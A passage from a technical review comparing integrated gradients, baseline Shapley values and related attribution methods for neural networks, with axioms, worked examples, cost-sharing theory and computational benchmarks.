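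Lerma and Lucas repaired the theorem by adding two conditions. The function must be Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than some fixed number $K$ times the distance the input moves. Linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling are all Lipschitz, and so is any network that stacks them. Cantor's staircase is not Lipschitz, because it climbs $1/2^k$ over some stretches of length $1/3^k$, and its average slope there, $(3/2)^k$, grows without limit as $k$ increases. The function must also be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. With these conditions, the proof changes little. Along a smooth path the output is a Lipschitz function of $\alpha$, and for such functions the fundamental theorem of calculus holds even if the slope is undefined on a set of zero length. The chain rule applies everywhere else.

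A Lipschitz function can still fail the condition on the path. By Rademacher's theorem, it is differentiable almost everywhere in space, but a line has no volume and can lie entirely within the set of points where the function is not differentiable. For most inputs, the line crosses a network's kinks only at isolated points, which do not affect the integral. But it can stay on a kink when units are tied. In an image region of uniform colour, neighbouring units that apply the same weights produce the same value. If the baseline is black, all pixels brighten in proportion along the line, so these units stay tied and a max-pooling layer that compares them is at a kink the whole way.

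The slope that the software picks by convention does not change the total attribution in a ReLU network, because the tied quantities change at the same rate along the line. But it can determine which of the tied features gets the credit.

### A single changed feature

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature has changed, the whole change in output must be attributed to that feature. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed a gap in this argument: completeness fixes the total attribution but doesn't prevent a method from giving it to a feature that stayed the same. For example, a rule that always credits the entire change to feature 2 is complete, but it violates sensitivity whenever only feature 1 has changed.

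IG gives every unchanged feature zero attribution because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Other monotone path methods also do this, because a feature that starts and ends at the same value stays constant along a monotone path.

The implication fails on a path that doubles back. Let $f = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,1)$ and input $(1,1)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the path first lowers $x_2$ to 0, then raises $x_1$ to 1, and then returns $x_2$ to 1. The output stays at 0 until the last leg, so $x_2$ gets the full credit of 1 and $x_1$ gets none. These attributions are complete, even though only $x_1$ differs between the baseline and the input. The argument for IG holds, but it depends on the form of the path as well as completeness. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still gives the original version without this qualification.

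### Implementation invariance

The other axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues treat as fundamental is implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same attributions, even if their weights differ. Training may arrive at either network by chance. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that because an attribution divides credit for the output among the inputs, it should not depend on how the network computes that output.

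Gradients have this property because a derivative depends only on the function. Software calculates it by backpropagation, which multiplies derivatives layer by layer, but by the chain rule the result is the same however we divide the function into layers. IG uses only gradients, the input and the baseline, so it has the property too.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack implementation invariance. They pass credit backwards through the layers using ratios of finite changes instead of derivatives, such as the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. A finite step can jump over a flat region, which deals with saturation, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general. It does hold in a simple chain, where each unit feeds only the next, because the intermediate changes cancel. Where several quantities meet,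 however, the method must divide their joint change among them, and the result can depend on which quantities the network combines first.

Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product $x_1x_2x_3$, where every feature goes from 0 to 1. They criticise Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value separately at each layer. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, Deep SHAP first gives 1/2 to $x_1x_2$ and 1/2 to $x_3$. It then splits the half for $x_1x_2$ equally, so $x_1$ gets 1/4. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead, $x_1$ gets 1/2.

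| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Layer by layer, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| IG, either way | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Baseline Shapley value, either way | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For IG, each partial derivative on the diagonal is $\alpha^2$, which averages 1/3. The layerwise attributions also violate symmetry, since they are unequal even though the three features are interchangeable in the function.

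DeepLIFT has the same problem in the ReLU network above. Replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ changes the inner sum only when $x_1$ is below 1, where the outer ReLU returns 0 in both versions, so the two networks compute the same function. Moving the features from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$ raises the output from 0 to 1. In the original network, the inner sum goes from −1 to 1, twice the change in the output, so DeepLIFT's standard rule halves the contributions of 3 and −1 and attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. In the rewritten network, the inner sum goes from 0 to 1, the same change as the output, so the rule attributes 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. IG attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks.

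These examples prove that layerwise rules can depend on the implementation, but not that the dependence is large in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues give no example from trained networks. Some changes to the implementation also leave the attributions alone. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights, for example, gives a different network that computes the same function, and DeepLIFT's attributions don't change.

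IG itself needs a small qualification, because its attributions can depend on how a function is written when the path runs along a kink. We can write $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Software usually takes the slope of ReLU at its kink to be 0. Along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, IG therefore gives all the credit to $x_2$ in the first version and to $x_1$ in the second.

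The baseline Shapley value is implementation-invariant without this exception, because it depends only on the model's outputs at the corners of the box. The axiom therefore counts against layerwise rules but does not help us choose between IG and the Shapley value.

### Calculating the integral

To approximate the integral with $m$ points on the line, Sundararajan and colleagues use the sum

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Bigr)$$

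For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with $x$ going from 0 to 2 and $m = 5$, the slope is evaluated at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. It is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the estimate is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$, while the correct attribution is 1. The estimate rises to 0.90 with 20 points, 0.96 with 50 and 0.993 with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to keep the error within 5%, but a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

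Better spacing of the points improves accuracy. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, uses 50 points by default. According to its *Integrated Gradients*, Captum places them by the Gauss–Legendre rule, which chooses their positions and weights together. With 50 points, the rule is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 99, although kinks reduce this advantage. The toolkit Xplique uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each step. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* recommends this rule as more accurate than a sum that uses only the slope at the start of each step.

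Completeness provides a check on the error. The exact attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so any gap between this number and the sum of the estimated attributions comes from the approximation. Computing $f(x) - f(x')$ takes only two runs of the model. Captum can return the gap along with the attributions, and in the introductory example on its home page the gap is less than a millionth. Google Cloud advises users of its own version to start with 50 points and add more until the gap is small enough, but it allows at most 100, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues used for translation.

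A small gap does not guarantee accurate attributions, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, let $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, with both features going from 0 to 1. The correct attributions are 1 and −1. With a single point, the sum above gives 2 and −2. These add up to the correct total of zero, so the gap is zero even though both attributions are double their correct values. A safer test is to add points until the individual attributions stop changing.

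### Cost

One gradient calculation returns the partial derivatives for all the features. It takes a few times as much computation as running the model, and the number of points needed on the line does not directly depend on the number of features. Computing the exact Shapley value generally requires the model's output for all $2^n$ coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which means about a million runs.

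Sampling random orders of the features avoids the exponential number of model runs, but it still takes a lot of computation for images. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one. Switching the pixels from baseline to input one at a time takes about 10,000 model runs per random order, and a good estimate averages over many orders. IG with 50 points takes 50 gradient calculations. In Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, computation likewise scales with the number of steps for IG, and with the number of features times the number of sampled orders for the Shapley value. DeepLIFT takes less computation than either, with one forward and one backward pass per input.

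This argument is weak for small models. A loan model with 10 features has only 1,024 coalitions, all of which a computer can evaluate quickly. For an image, an analyst can group the pixels into 100 regions and treat each region as a player, which reduces the number of model runs for one random order from 10,000 to 100. For ensembles of decision trees, special algorithms compute exact Shapley values in reasonable time. IG does not apply to these ensembles because their output changes in jumps.

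### Intermediate inputs

The two methods also run the model on different inputs. With a black baseline, integrated gradients uses dimmed copies of the image, which are the points on the straight line. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* compares $\alpha$ to a slider that scales all the pixels to black. The Shapley value uses images in which some pixels have their actual values and the rest are black. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such images, which can be very unlike the training data, would distort the attributions.

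They presented this as speculation, and it favours IG only for some kinds of data. A photograph at 2% brightness is also unlike most training images, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the early part of a line from a zero baseline can lie outside the data. For text, the comparison may favour the Shapley value. A language network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and IG usually starts from a list of zeros. Halfway along the line, each list generally represents no word, whereas a patchwork is still a sentence with some words blanked out. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the zero embedding is not a valid input, but defend its use by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

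### Finding faults in models

Sundararajan and colleagues also used IG to debug networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target, several atoms got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond contributed identically. In a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, IG showed that the word "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question.

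These cases show that IG can reveal real faults. They are weaker evidence that IG is better than other attribution methods, because Sundararajan and colleagues did not test whether Shapley values or DeepLIFT would have revealed the same faults.

### Recommendations in current software

In 2026, the documentation of the main toolkits still follows the original case closely. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* calls sensitivity and implementation invariance the "cornerstones" of IG. The *Integrated Gradients* page of Interpreto, a toolkit for explaining language models, recommends the method as a remedy for the saturation and noise of plain gradients. Google Cloud recommends IG for differentiable models, especially those with many features, and a sampled version of the Shapley value for models without usable gradients. Sampling also works for differentiable models but, according to Google Cloud,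 takes more computation than necessary. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* likewise assigns IG to neural networks and sampled Shapley values to boosted trees.

As IG takes more steps, its sum approaches the Aumann–Shapley value, so where this differs from the discrete Shapley value, extra steps don't close the gap. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* blurs the difference by saying that more steps give a more precise approximation of the Shapley value, but Google Cloud's technical reference for programmers describes the limit correctly. The limitations page also suggests using a black and a white baseline together. With a black baseline alone, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even when the model is identifying a blackbird, as Lundstrom and colleagues remark.

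In March 2026, Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI, the service these two pages describe. It plans to shut the service down in March 2027.

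## The case for the discrete Shapley value

In the 1990s, several economists found faults in the Aumann–Shapley method that affect even smooth functions and that the Shapley–Shubik method avoids. Applied to models, this is an argument for using the discrete Shapley value even when gradients are available, although Google Cloud's documentation treats it as a fallback for models without usable gradients. The discrete method switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one step, even if the feature is continuous. If an applicant earns 50,000 and the baseline income is 20,000, the explanation depends only on the model's outputs at those two incomes, and not on its output at an income between them, such as 31,000.

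IG also satisfies Shapley's own axioms of completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry, so they give no reason to prefer the discrete value. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy these axioms when features are continuous. The case for the discrete value therefore rests on two further axioms, demand monotonicity and ordinality.

### Demand monotonicity

In cost sharing, demand monotonicity means that nobody can reduce their bill by demanding more. *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) reports that Hervé Moulin and other economists criticised the Aumann–Shapley method for violating it.

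Suppose a firm pays a fixed fee of 1 once it produces at least 10 units each of goods A and B. A path method follows a path from zero to the actual quantities and charges the fee to whichever good reaches 10 second. If demand is 20 for A and 30 for B, then along the diagonal B reaches 10 a third of the way and A reaches it halfway, so the method charges A the whole fee. If demand for A rises to 40, A reaches 10 a quarter of the way along, and the method charges B instead. A's customers therefore avoid the fee by demanding more. The Shapley–Shubik method charges each good half the fee in both cases.

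Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. They considered methods that satisfy additivity and dummy, and asked which of four further axioms such methods can combine. Two of the four are scale invariance and demand monotonicity. The others apply when the cost depends only on total demand: proportionality, and an upper bound on what each good can pay. Only three pairs turn out to be possible:

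| Axioms | Methods that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance and demand monotonicity | Random order methods |
| Demand monotonicity and the upper bound | Serial cost sharing |
| Scale invariance and proportionality | Aumann–Shapley |

A random order method raises the quantities from zero to their full demands one at a time, and averages the resulting charges over the possible orders with fixed weights. For example, a method might always raise good A first. If we also require symmetry, the only method left is Shapley–Shubik, which gives every order the same weight. Sun and Sundararajan restate this theorem with the added condition that cost shares vary continuously as a demand approaches zero.

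The fee example shows why these axioms force the path onto the edges of the box, if we assume that the method is a mixture of path methods. Scale invariance lets us choose units in which every demand equals 1, so the fraction of each good's demand covered at any point on the path cannot depend on the size of the demands. Raising A's demand therefore makes A reach its threshold sooner, and A's share of the fee can only fall or stay the same. Demand monotonicity rules out a fall, so the goods must reach their thresholds in the same order for all demands and all thresholds. This is possible only if one good rises to its full demand before the other starts. The argument does not depend on the jump in the fee, since a steep but smooth rise in cost has nearly the same effect.

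### From cost functions to models

A cost function starts from zero demand and never falls as demand rises, while a model's score can fall as a feature rises. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore turn each attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. Affine scale invariance lets them move every baseline value to zero and reverse any feature that decreases from its baseline. For example, a temperature that falls from 20 to 15 degrees becomes a quantity that rises from 0 to 5. If the model's slopes are bounded, adding a steep enough linear function to the model gives a function that never falls. By linearity, the attributions for the original model are the cost shares for the new function minus those for the linear one.

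For example, let $f = x_1x_2 - x_1$, with both features going from 0 to 1. The output falls as $x_1$ rises when $x_2 < 1$. Adding $x_1 + x_2$ gives $x_1x_2 + x_2$, which never falls as either feature rises. The Shapley–Shubik shares for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1/2 and 3/2 for $x_1x_2 + x_2$, and 1 and 1 for $x_1 + x_2$. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives −1/2 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$, which are also the baseline Shapley values of $f$.

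Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the baseline Shapley value is the only complete attribution method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the same argument shows that IG is the only such method. However, the original theorem assumes smooth cost functions, and *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) leaves extending it to neural networks to future work.

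The baseline Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity. Each marginal contribution is the output with feature $i$ at its actual value minus the output with feature $i$ at its baseline value, with the other features held fixed. If the model's output never falls as feature $i$ rises, raising the feature's actual value cannot lower the first output and does not change the second.

Features don't pay a share of a cost, so demand monotonicity needs a different justification for models. Sundararajan and Najmi are concerned that if a feature's attribution falls when the feature rises, users may wrongly conclude that the feature lowers the score. Their example is the version of the Shapley value based on conditional expectations, applied to the model $100x + y$ with three equally common data points, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With $x = 1$, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1 but lowers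 the attribution of $y$ from about 16.1 to −7.9. Demand monotonicity therefore also favours the baseline version over some other versions of the Shapley value.

### The minimum of two features

The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows most clearly how the baseline Shapley value differs from IG. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$, $x_2$ is the smaller feature along the straight path from baseline to input, so IG gives it the entire change of 1. The baseline Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both features have switched to their input values.

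The February 2020 preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper mistakenly gives the Shapley values for this example as 2.5 and −1.5. By the paper's definition, an absent feature takes its baseline value, here zero, so the correct values are 1/2 each. A negative value is impossible because the minimum never falls when a feature rises. We get the printed numbers if we drop absent features from the minimum, so that $x_1$ alone is worth 5 while $x_2$ alone and the pair are each worth 1. The preprint explains the negative number by describing $x_2$ as pulling the minimum down, but the correct values don't support that interpretation.

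Now fix $x_2$ at 3 and raise $x_1$ slightly, from 2.9 to 3.1:

| Input | Output | IG for $x_1$ | IG for $x_2$ | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2.9, 3)$ | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 1.45 |
| $(3.1, 3)$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The output rises, but the IG attribution of $x_1$ falls from 2.9 to 0, which violates demand monotonicity. The Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from 1.45 to 1.5.

### Credit for the scarce feature

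IG's defenders can reply that the scarce feature deserves the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi find IG's answer at $(5,1)$ reasonable if we regard $x_2$ as the critical variable, and they don't conclude that either method is better. Suppose a bakery has enough flour for five cakes and enough eggs for one. At every point on the diagonal, only more eggs would have allowed more cake. If the bakery has eggs for 3 cakes and its flour increases from 2.9 cakes' worth to 3.1, eggs replace flour as the scarce ingredient. On this reading, the drop in flour's credit from 2.9 to 0 reflects a real change in what limits the bakery.

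Still, the bakery could not have made any cake without flour, and at $(5,1)$ IG gives flour the same zero as an ingredient that isn't in the recipe. A baker who only wants to know what to buy next can already get that from the gradient at the input.

The reply is also weaker when no feature is the scarce one. Two resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, which increases with either resistance. This function has no kink for positive resistances, and neither resistor takes over from the other as the limiting one. If both are 1 ohm, the total is 0.5 ohms, and IG with a baseline of zero attributes 0.25 to each. Replacing the first with a 4-ohm resistor raises the total to 0.8 ohms but lowers the first resistor's IG attribution to 0.16, while its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

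IG can violate demand monotonicity only if the slope with respect to a feature falls somewhere as that feature rises. With a baseline of zero, a feature's IG attribution is its value times its average slope along the line from the baseline to the input. If the slope never falls as the feature rises, raising the feature cannot lower either factor. Sun and Sundararajan cite Redekop's observation that the Aumann–Shapley method meets all the axioms of the Shapley–Shubik theorem when marginal costs increase. The objection therefore applies to models with diminishing returns, such as a credit score that responds less and less to extra income.

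### Changes of scale

Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance, so changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit affects neither. *Ordinal cost sharing* (Sprumont, 1998) proposes a stronger axiom, ordinality, which requires cost shares to stay the same under essentially any increasing change of scale, including nonlinear ones such as taking logarithms. The paper derives the Shapley–Shubik method from axioms that include ordinality and shows that the Aumann–Shapley method violates ordinality.

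Suppose a model values a square plot of land at its area $x_1$ times the price per unit of area $x_2$. Both features go from 0 to 1, and IG attributes 1/2 to each. If we instead describe the plot by its side length, $u = \sqrt{x_1}$, the model becomes $u^2x_2$ and gives every plot the same value as before, but IG now attributes 2/3 to the size of the plot and 1/3 to the price. The attributions change because a straight line in $u$ and $x_2$ is a curve in $x_1$ and $x_2$. Halfway along it, the side length and the price have both reached 0.5, but the area has reached only 0.25. More of the increase in area happens late, when the price is already high, so IG attributes more to the area.

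The baseline Shapley value is 1/2 for each feature on either scale, because changing the scale relabels the corners of the box without changing the outputs there.

In an example of Sprumont's that Wang and Zhu repeat, two locations share the cost of travel to a common destination. If demand is measured in distance, the cost is $t_1 + \sqrt{t_2} + t_1\sqrt{t_2}$, and at $(1,1)$ the Aumann–Shapley shares are 5/3 and 4/3. If it is measured in travel time, the cost becomes $t_1 + t_2 + t_1t_2$ and the shares are 3/2 each. The Shapley–Shubik shares are 3/2 each in both cases.

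Analysts often take the logarithm of incomes and prices before they train a model, and this can change IG attributions substantially. Suppose a tax bill equals income times the tax rate. Income rises from 1,000 in the baseline to 100,000, and the rate from 0 to 20%, so the bill rises by 20,000. IG attributes 9,900 of this to income if the model takes income directly, and about 15,700 if it takes the logarithm of income and computes the same bill. The baseline Shapley value of income is 9,900 in both cases.

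One possible answer is that the scale on which a network receives its inputs is part of the model, so an explanation may depend on it. This is more plausible for some features than for others. A credit grade from 1 to 7 ranks borrowers by risk, but the difference in risk between grades 2 and 3 need not equal the difference between 6 and 7. Even for pixels, image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so scaling the stored numbers down evenly doesn't dim the light evenly.

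Ordinality also involves a tradeoff. Wang and Zhu point out that no additive method that satisfies the dummy axiom is both ordinal and proportional, and they obtain both properties only by giving up additivity.

### Models without gradients

The baseline Shapley value needs no gradients, so it also applies to decision trees. Suppose a tree gives applicants a score of 1 if their income is at least 30,000 and their debts are at most 10,000, and 0 otherwise. The baseline applicant earns 20,000 and owes 15,000, and the actual applicant earns 40,000 and owes 5,000. The score rises from 0 to 1, but its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so integrated gradients attributes nothing to either feature. The baseline Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the score rises only when both features change.

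Feng, Zhou and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo recommend the discrete value mainly for this reason in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022). They compare the two methods on tabular data, where tree-based models are common. The methods gave fairly similar attributions in their simulations, so they base their choice on convenience and range of application. They also mention a 2019 extension of IG to functions with jumps, but note that it simply applies the baseline Shapley value at the jumps.

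The discrete Shapley value also suits features that have no intermediate values, because it only switches features between their baseline and actual values. An applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't, so an input of 0.5 for that feature describes no possible applicant. A network will still accept that input, and IG uses the network's gradient there.

### Computing time

For images, the main obstacle is the number of model runs. Schut and colleagues treat each colour value of each pixel as a feature and time how long it takes to switch every feature from baseline to input once, in a single random order. They also time their own faster method, which divides the random order into groups and moves each group from baseline to input along a straight line. This method is the same as IG when there is only one group, and the same as the baseline Shapley value when every feature has its own group.

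| Network | Features | One at a time | In eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for clothing images | 784 | 0.33 seconds | 0.014 seconds |
| ResNet50, a standard image classifier | 150,528 | 696 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Vision transformer, a larger classifier | 442,368 | 6,064 seconds | 0.28 seconds |

Schut and colleagues used an average over 10,000 orders as their reference for the clothing images. At this speed, computing it takes nearly an hour per image. The same number of orders would take about 80 days on ResNet50, where the faster method takes about four minutes with eight groups and 1,024 orders. Eight groups were enough to bring the results very close to the reference on the clothing images, but no such reference exists for the larger networks.

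Schut and colleagues also ran a deletion test, a kind of test that Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted. It replaces pixels with baseline values, starting with the highest attribution, and averages the network's score along the way, so a lower average is better. On ResNet50, Schut and colleagues' switching method averaged 0.014 and IG averaged 0.060. The test favours switching methods because they also compute attributions by running the network on partly blanked images. IG did better, with 0.080 against 0.183, when the researchers computed attributions with a black baseline but replaced the deleted pixels with white. Across all 20 pairings of two different baselines, IG had the lower average in 8 and the switching method in 12.

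### Mixed inputs

The discrete Shapley value evaluates the model on inputs that mix baseline and actual feature values, and these can be as unrealistic for tabular data as for images. Suppose the baseline applicant is 25 years old with 2 years of work experience, and the actual applicant is 60 with 35 years. Switching experience to its actual value before age produces a 25-year-old who has worked for 35 years. The midpoint of IG's straight-line path is an applicant aged 42.5 with 18.5 years of experience, who could easily exist.

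The training data contain no impossible applicants, so the model's scores for them are largely arbitrary, yet these scores count towards the Shapley value as much as those at any other corner of the box. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) shows that this also allows deliberate manipulation. A lender could alter its model's scores only for improbable combinations of features, and so change real applicants' explanations without changing their scores. Versions of the Shapley value that use conditional expectations to stay close to the data are also vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

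## The case for paths other than the straight line

Unrealistic inputs are a problem for both IG and the discrete Shapley value. For IG, the problem arises because points on the straight line may not resemble any real data. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its latitude and longitude, the baseline is a flat in Barcelona and the input is one in Rome. The straight line between them runs mostly over the sea, where there are no training data. A path along the coast would avoid this. Several research groups therefore treat the path as a modelling choice.

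The choice of path can change attributions a great deal. Let $f = x_1x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 1. The attribution of $x_1$ is the integral of $x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ along the path, which is the area under the path in the unit square. This area is 1/2 for the straight line and 1/3 for the path $x_2 = x_1^2$. Across all monotone paths, it can take any value from 0 to 1.

### Dividing credit along a fixed path

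Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate two questions that the IG formula answers together: which path to follow, and how to divide the change in output along it. For the division, they prove a uniqueness theorem. Take a smooth path $\gamma$ that never stops moving, and define feature $i$'s trace as

$$h_i(t) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)$$

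This is the rate at which feature $i$'s movement changes the output at time $t$. The theorem says that feature $i$ must get $\int_0^1 h_i(t)\,dt$, the Aumann–Shapley line integral, if the rule is complete and linear and also has these properties:

- A feature whose trace is zero along the whole path gets zero (a version of dummy).
- The speed of travel along the path makes no difference.
- A feature's attribution depends on the model only through that feature's own trace, and does so continuously.

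The theorem also assumes that if feature $i$ has a certain trace in one model, there is another model in which it has the same trace and every other feature has a trace of zero. For $x_1x_2$ on the diagonal, both traces equal $t$. In the model $x_1^2/2$, $x_1$ also has the trace $t$, but $x_2$ has the trace 0. Its output rises by 1/2, and by dummy and completeness $x_1$ gets all of it. Because $x_1$ has the same trace in both models, it must also get 1/2 in $x_1x_2$. The general proof follows the same steps.

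The assumption can fail on a path that crosses itself. When the path loops back to a point, the output there is the same as before, so the traces of all the features must together cancel out over the loop. If one feature's trace doesn't cancel by itself, the traces of other features must offset it. The line integral still exists on such a path, but its uniqueness no longer follows from the theorem.

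The proof needs only completeness, dummy, separate traces and the condition that a feature's attribution depends on its own trace. That last condition does most of the work and is already close to the conclusion. It excludes the baseline Shapley value from the start, because that value depends on corners of the box that the path may never visit. The theorem also applies equally to straight and curved paths, so it gives no reason to prefer either. (Friedman's theorem from cost sharing is more ambitious, because it doesn't assume a path at all.)

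### Choosing a path by optimal transport

Zhang and colleagues choose the path using optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. A flow carries each sample from a reference distribution, such as random noise, to an image, so that the resulting images are distributed like real ones. Many flows do this, and Zhang and colleagues choose the one with the least kinetic action, which is the squared speed averaged over all samples and over time. To explain an image, they follow the flow back to the reference sample it came from and integrate the model's gradient along that route. The flow doesn't depend on the model they want to explain, so linearity still holds. Completeness also holds, with the reference sample as the baseline.

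In the least-action flow, every sample moves in a straight line at constant speed, because a detour or a change of speed would add to the action. The optimisation only determines which noise sample is paired with which image. With a single feature, it matches by rank, so the lowest reference value is paired with the lowest value in the data and the median with the median. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the ideal version of their method is therefore IG from a matched baseline. Their method supports using a different baseline rather than a curved path. They also do not claim that the intermediate points look like real images.

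The exact flow cannot be computed for images, so Rectified Flow approximates it by training a neural network to give the velocity at each point. A second round of training, Reflow, uses the start and end points of the learned routes to straighten them. In a test with two ten-dimensional normal distributions, where the exact answer is known, the action exceeded the minimum by 22% before Reflow and by 0.2% after. Reflow also made explanations more repeatable, raising the rank correlation between attributions from 0.66 to 0.88 across flows trained from three random starts.

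Their most informative experiment separates the effect of the baseline from that of the path. On a subset of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it compares ordinary IG with two methods that share a matched baseline. One follows the slightly curved path of a flow without Reflow, and the other follows a straight line. Lower scores are better for deletion, which here replaces pixels with black or blurred ones, and higher scores are better for insertion, the reverse test.

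| Baseline | Path | Deletion (black) | Deletion (blurred) | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Straight | 0.183 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Matched | Learned curve | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.430 |
| Matched | Straight | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.429 |

The matched baseline improves all three scores, but the curved path does not improve them consistently. The transport method's advantage over ordinary IG also varies with the data. In the main benchmarks, deletion with black pixels gave 0.456 for the transport method and 0.670 for IG on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of almost 1. On photographs of faces, the scores were 0.184 and 0.188.

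### Averaging over many baselines

Another way to handle the choice of baseline is to use many baselines. Expected gradients draws them at random from the training data, computes IG from each and averages the results. Each path is still straight, but the average depends on the gradients along many lines rather than one.

Most of the axioms still hold in some form. Lundstrom and colleagues show that linearity, dummy, implementation invariance and affine scale invariance hold unchanged. Completeness now means that the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. Symmetry requires that swapping the two features leave the distribution of baselines unchanged. Under non-decreasing positivity, no feature gets a negative attribution if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. This axiom now applies only if that condition holds for every baseline.

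Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, construct baselines from coalitions of image patches. They keep a random selection of patches and set the rest to a default value, then compute IG from each resulting image to the full image and average the results. They aim to imitate the Shapley value's many paths with the smaller amount of computation IG needs, and they report that the attributions closely match the distribution of Shapley values in a simulated maze.

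Liu and colleagues acknowledge two gaps between their method and the Shapley value: it samples only some of the coalitions, and IG only approximates the marginal contributions. The method's attributions can also be smaller than the Shapley values. For example, let $f = x_1 + x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 1. Half of the baselines are $(0,0)$, a quarter are $(1,0)$ and a quarter are $(0,1)$. A feature that is already 1 in the baseline gets an attribution of 0, so each feature averages 3/4, although it adds 1 to the output. Liu and colleagues want only relative contributions, which are correct here.

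Their published algorithm also samples coalition sizes in the wrong proportions. In the Shapley formula, every size from 0 to $n-1$ is equally likely. The algorithm instead chooses a size in proportion to the weight of a single coalition of that size, which is much larger for very small and very large coalitions than for medium-sized ones. With ten patches, about 86% of the baselines show none or nine of them, compared with 20% under the Shapley formula.

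### Paths that follow low gradients

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) keeps the baseline but changes the path, to remove the specks that IG often produces on irrelevant parts of a photograph. The gradient can be large along the straight line even where the output hardly changes. The positive and negative contributions cancel in the total, but they can still accumulate in individual pixels.

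Guided IG starts at the baseline and computes the gradient. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, it selects the 10% with the smallest slopes, ignoring sign, and moves only those towards the input. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until every pixel has arrived. The pixels the model is most sensitive to therefore tend to move last. (Sarpong and Commey describe the reverse, a path that follows the steepest slopes.) An optional setting divides the straight line into segments and applies the procedure to each, which forces the path back to the line at points called anchors.

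Guided IG satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it also satisfies symmetry, although Sarpong and Commey write that it does not. If two interchangeable features have equal values, their slopes are equal, so the idealised rule moves them together and gives them equal credit.

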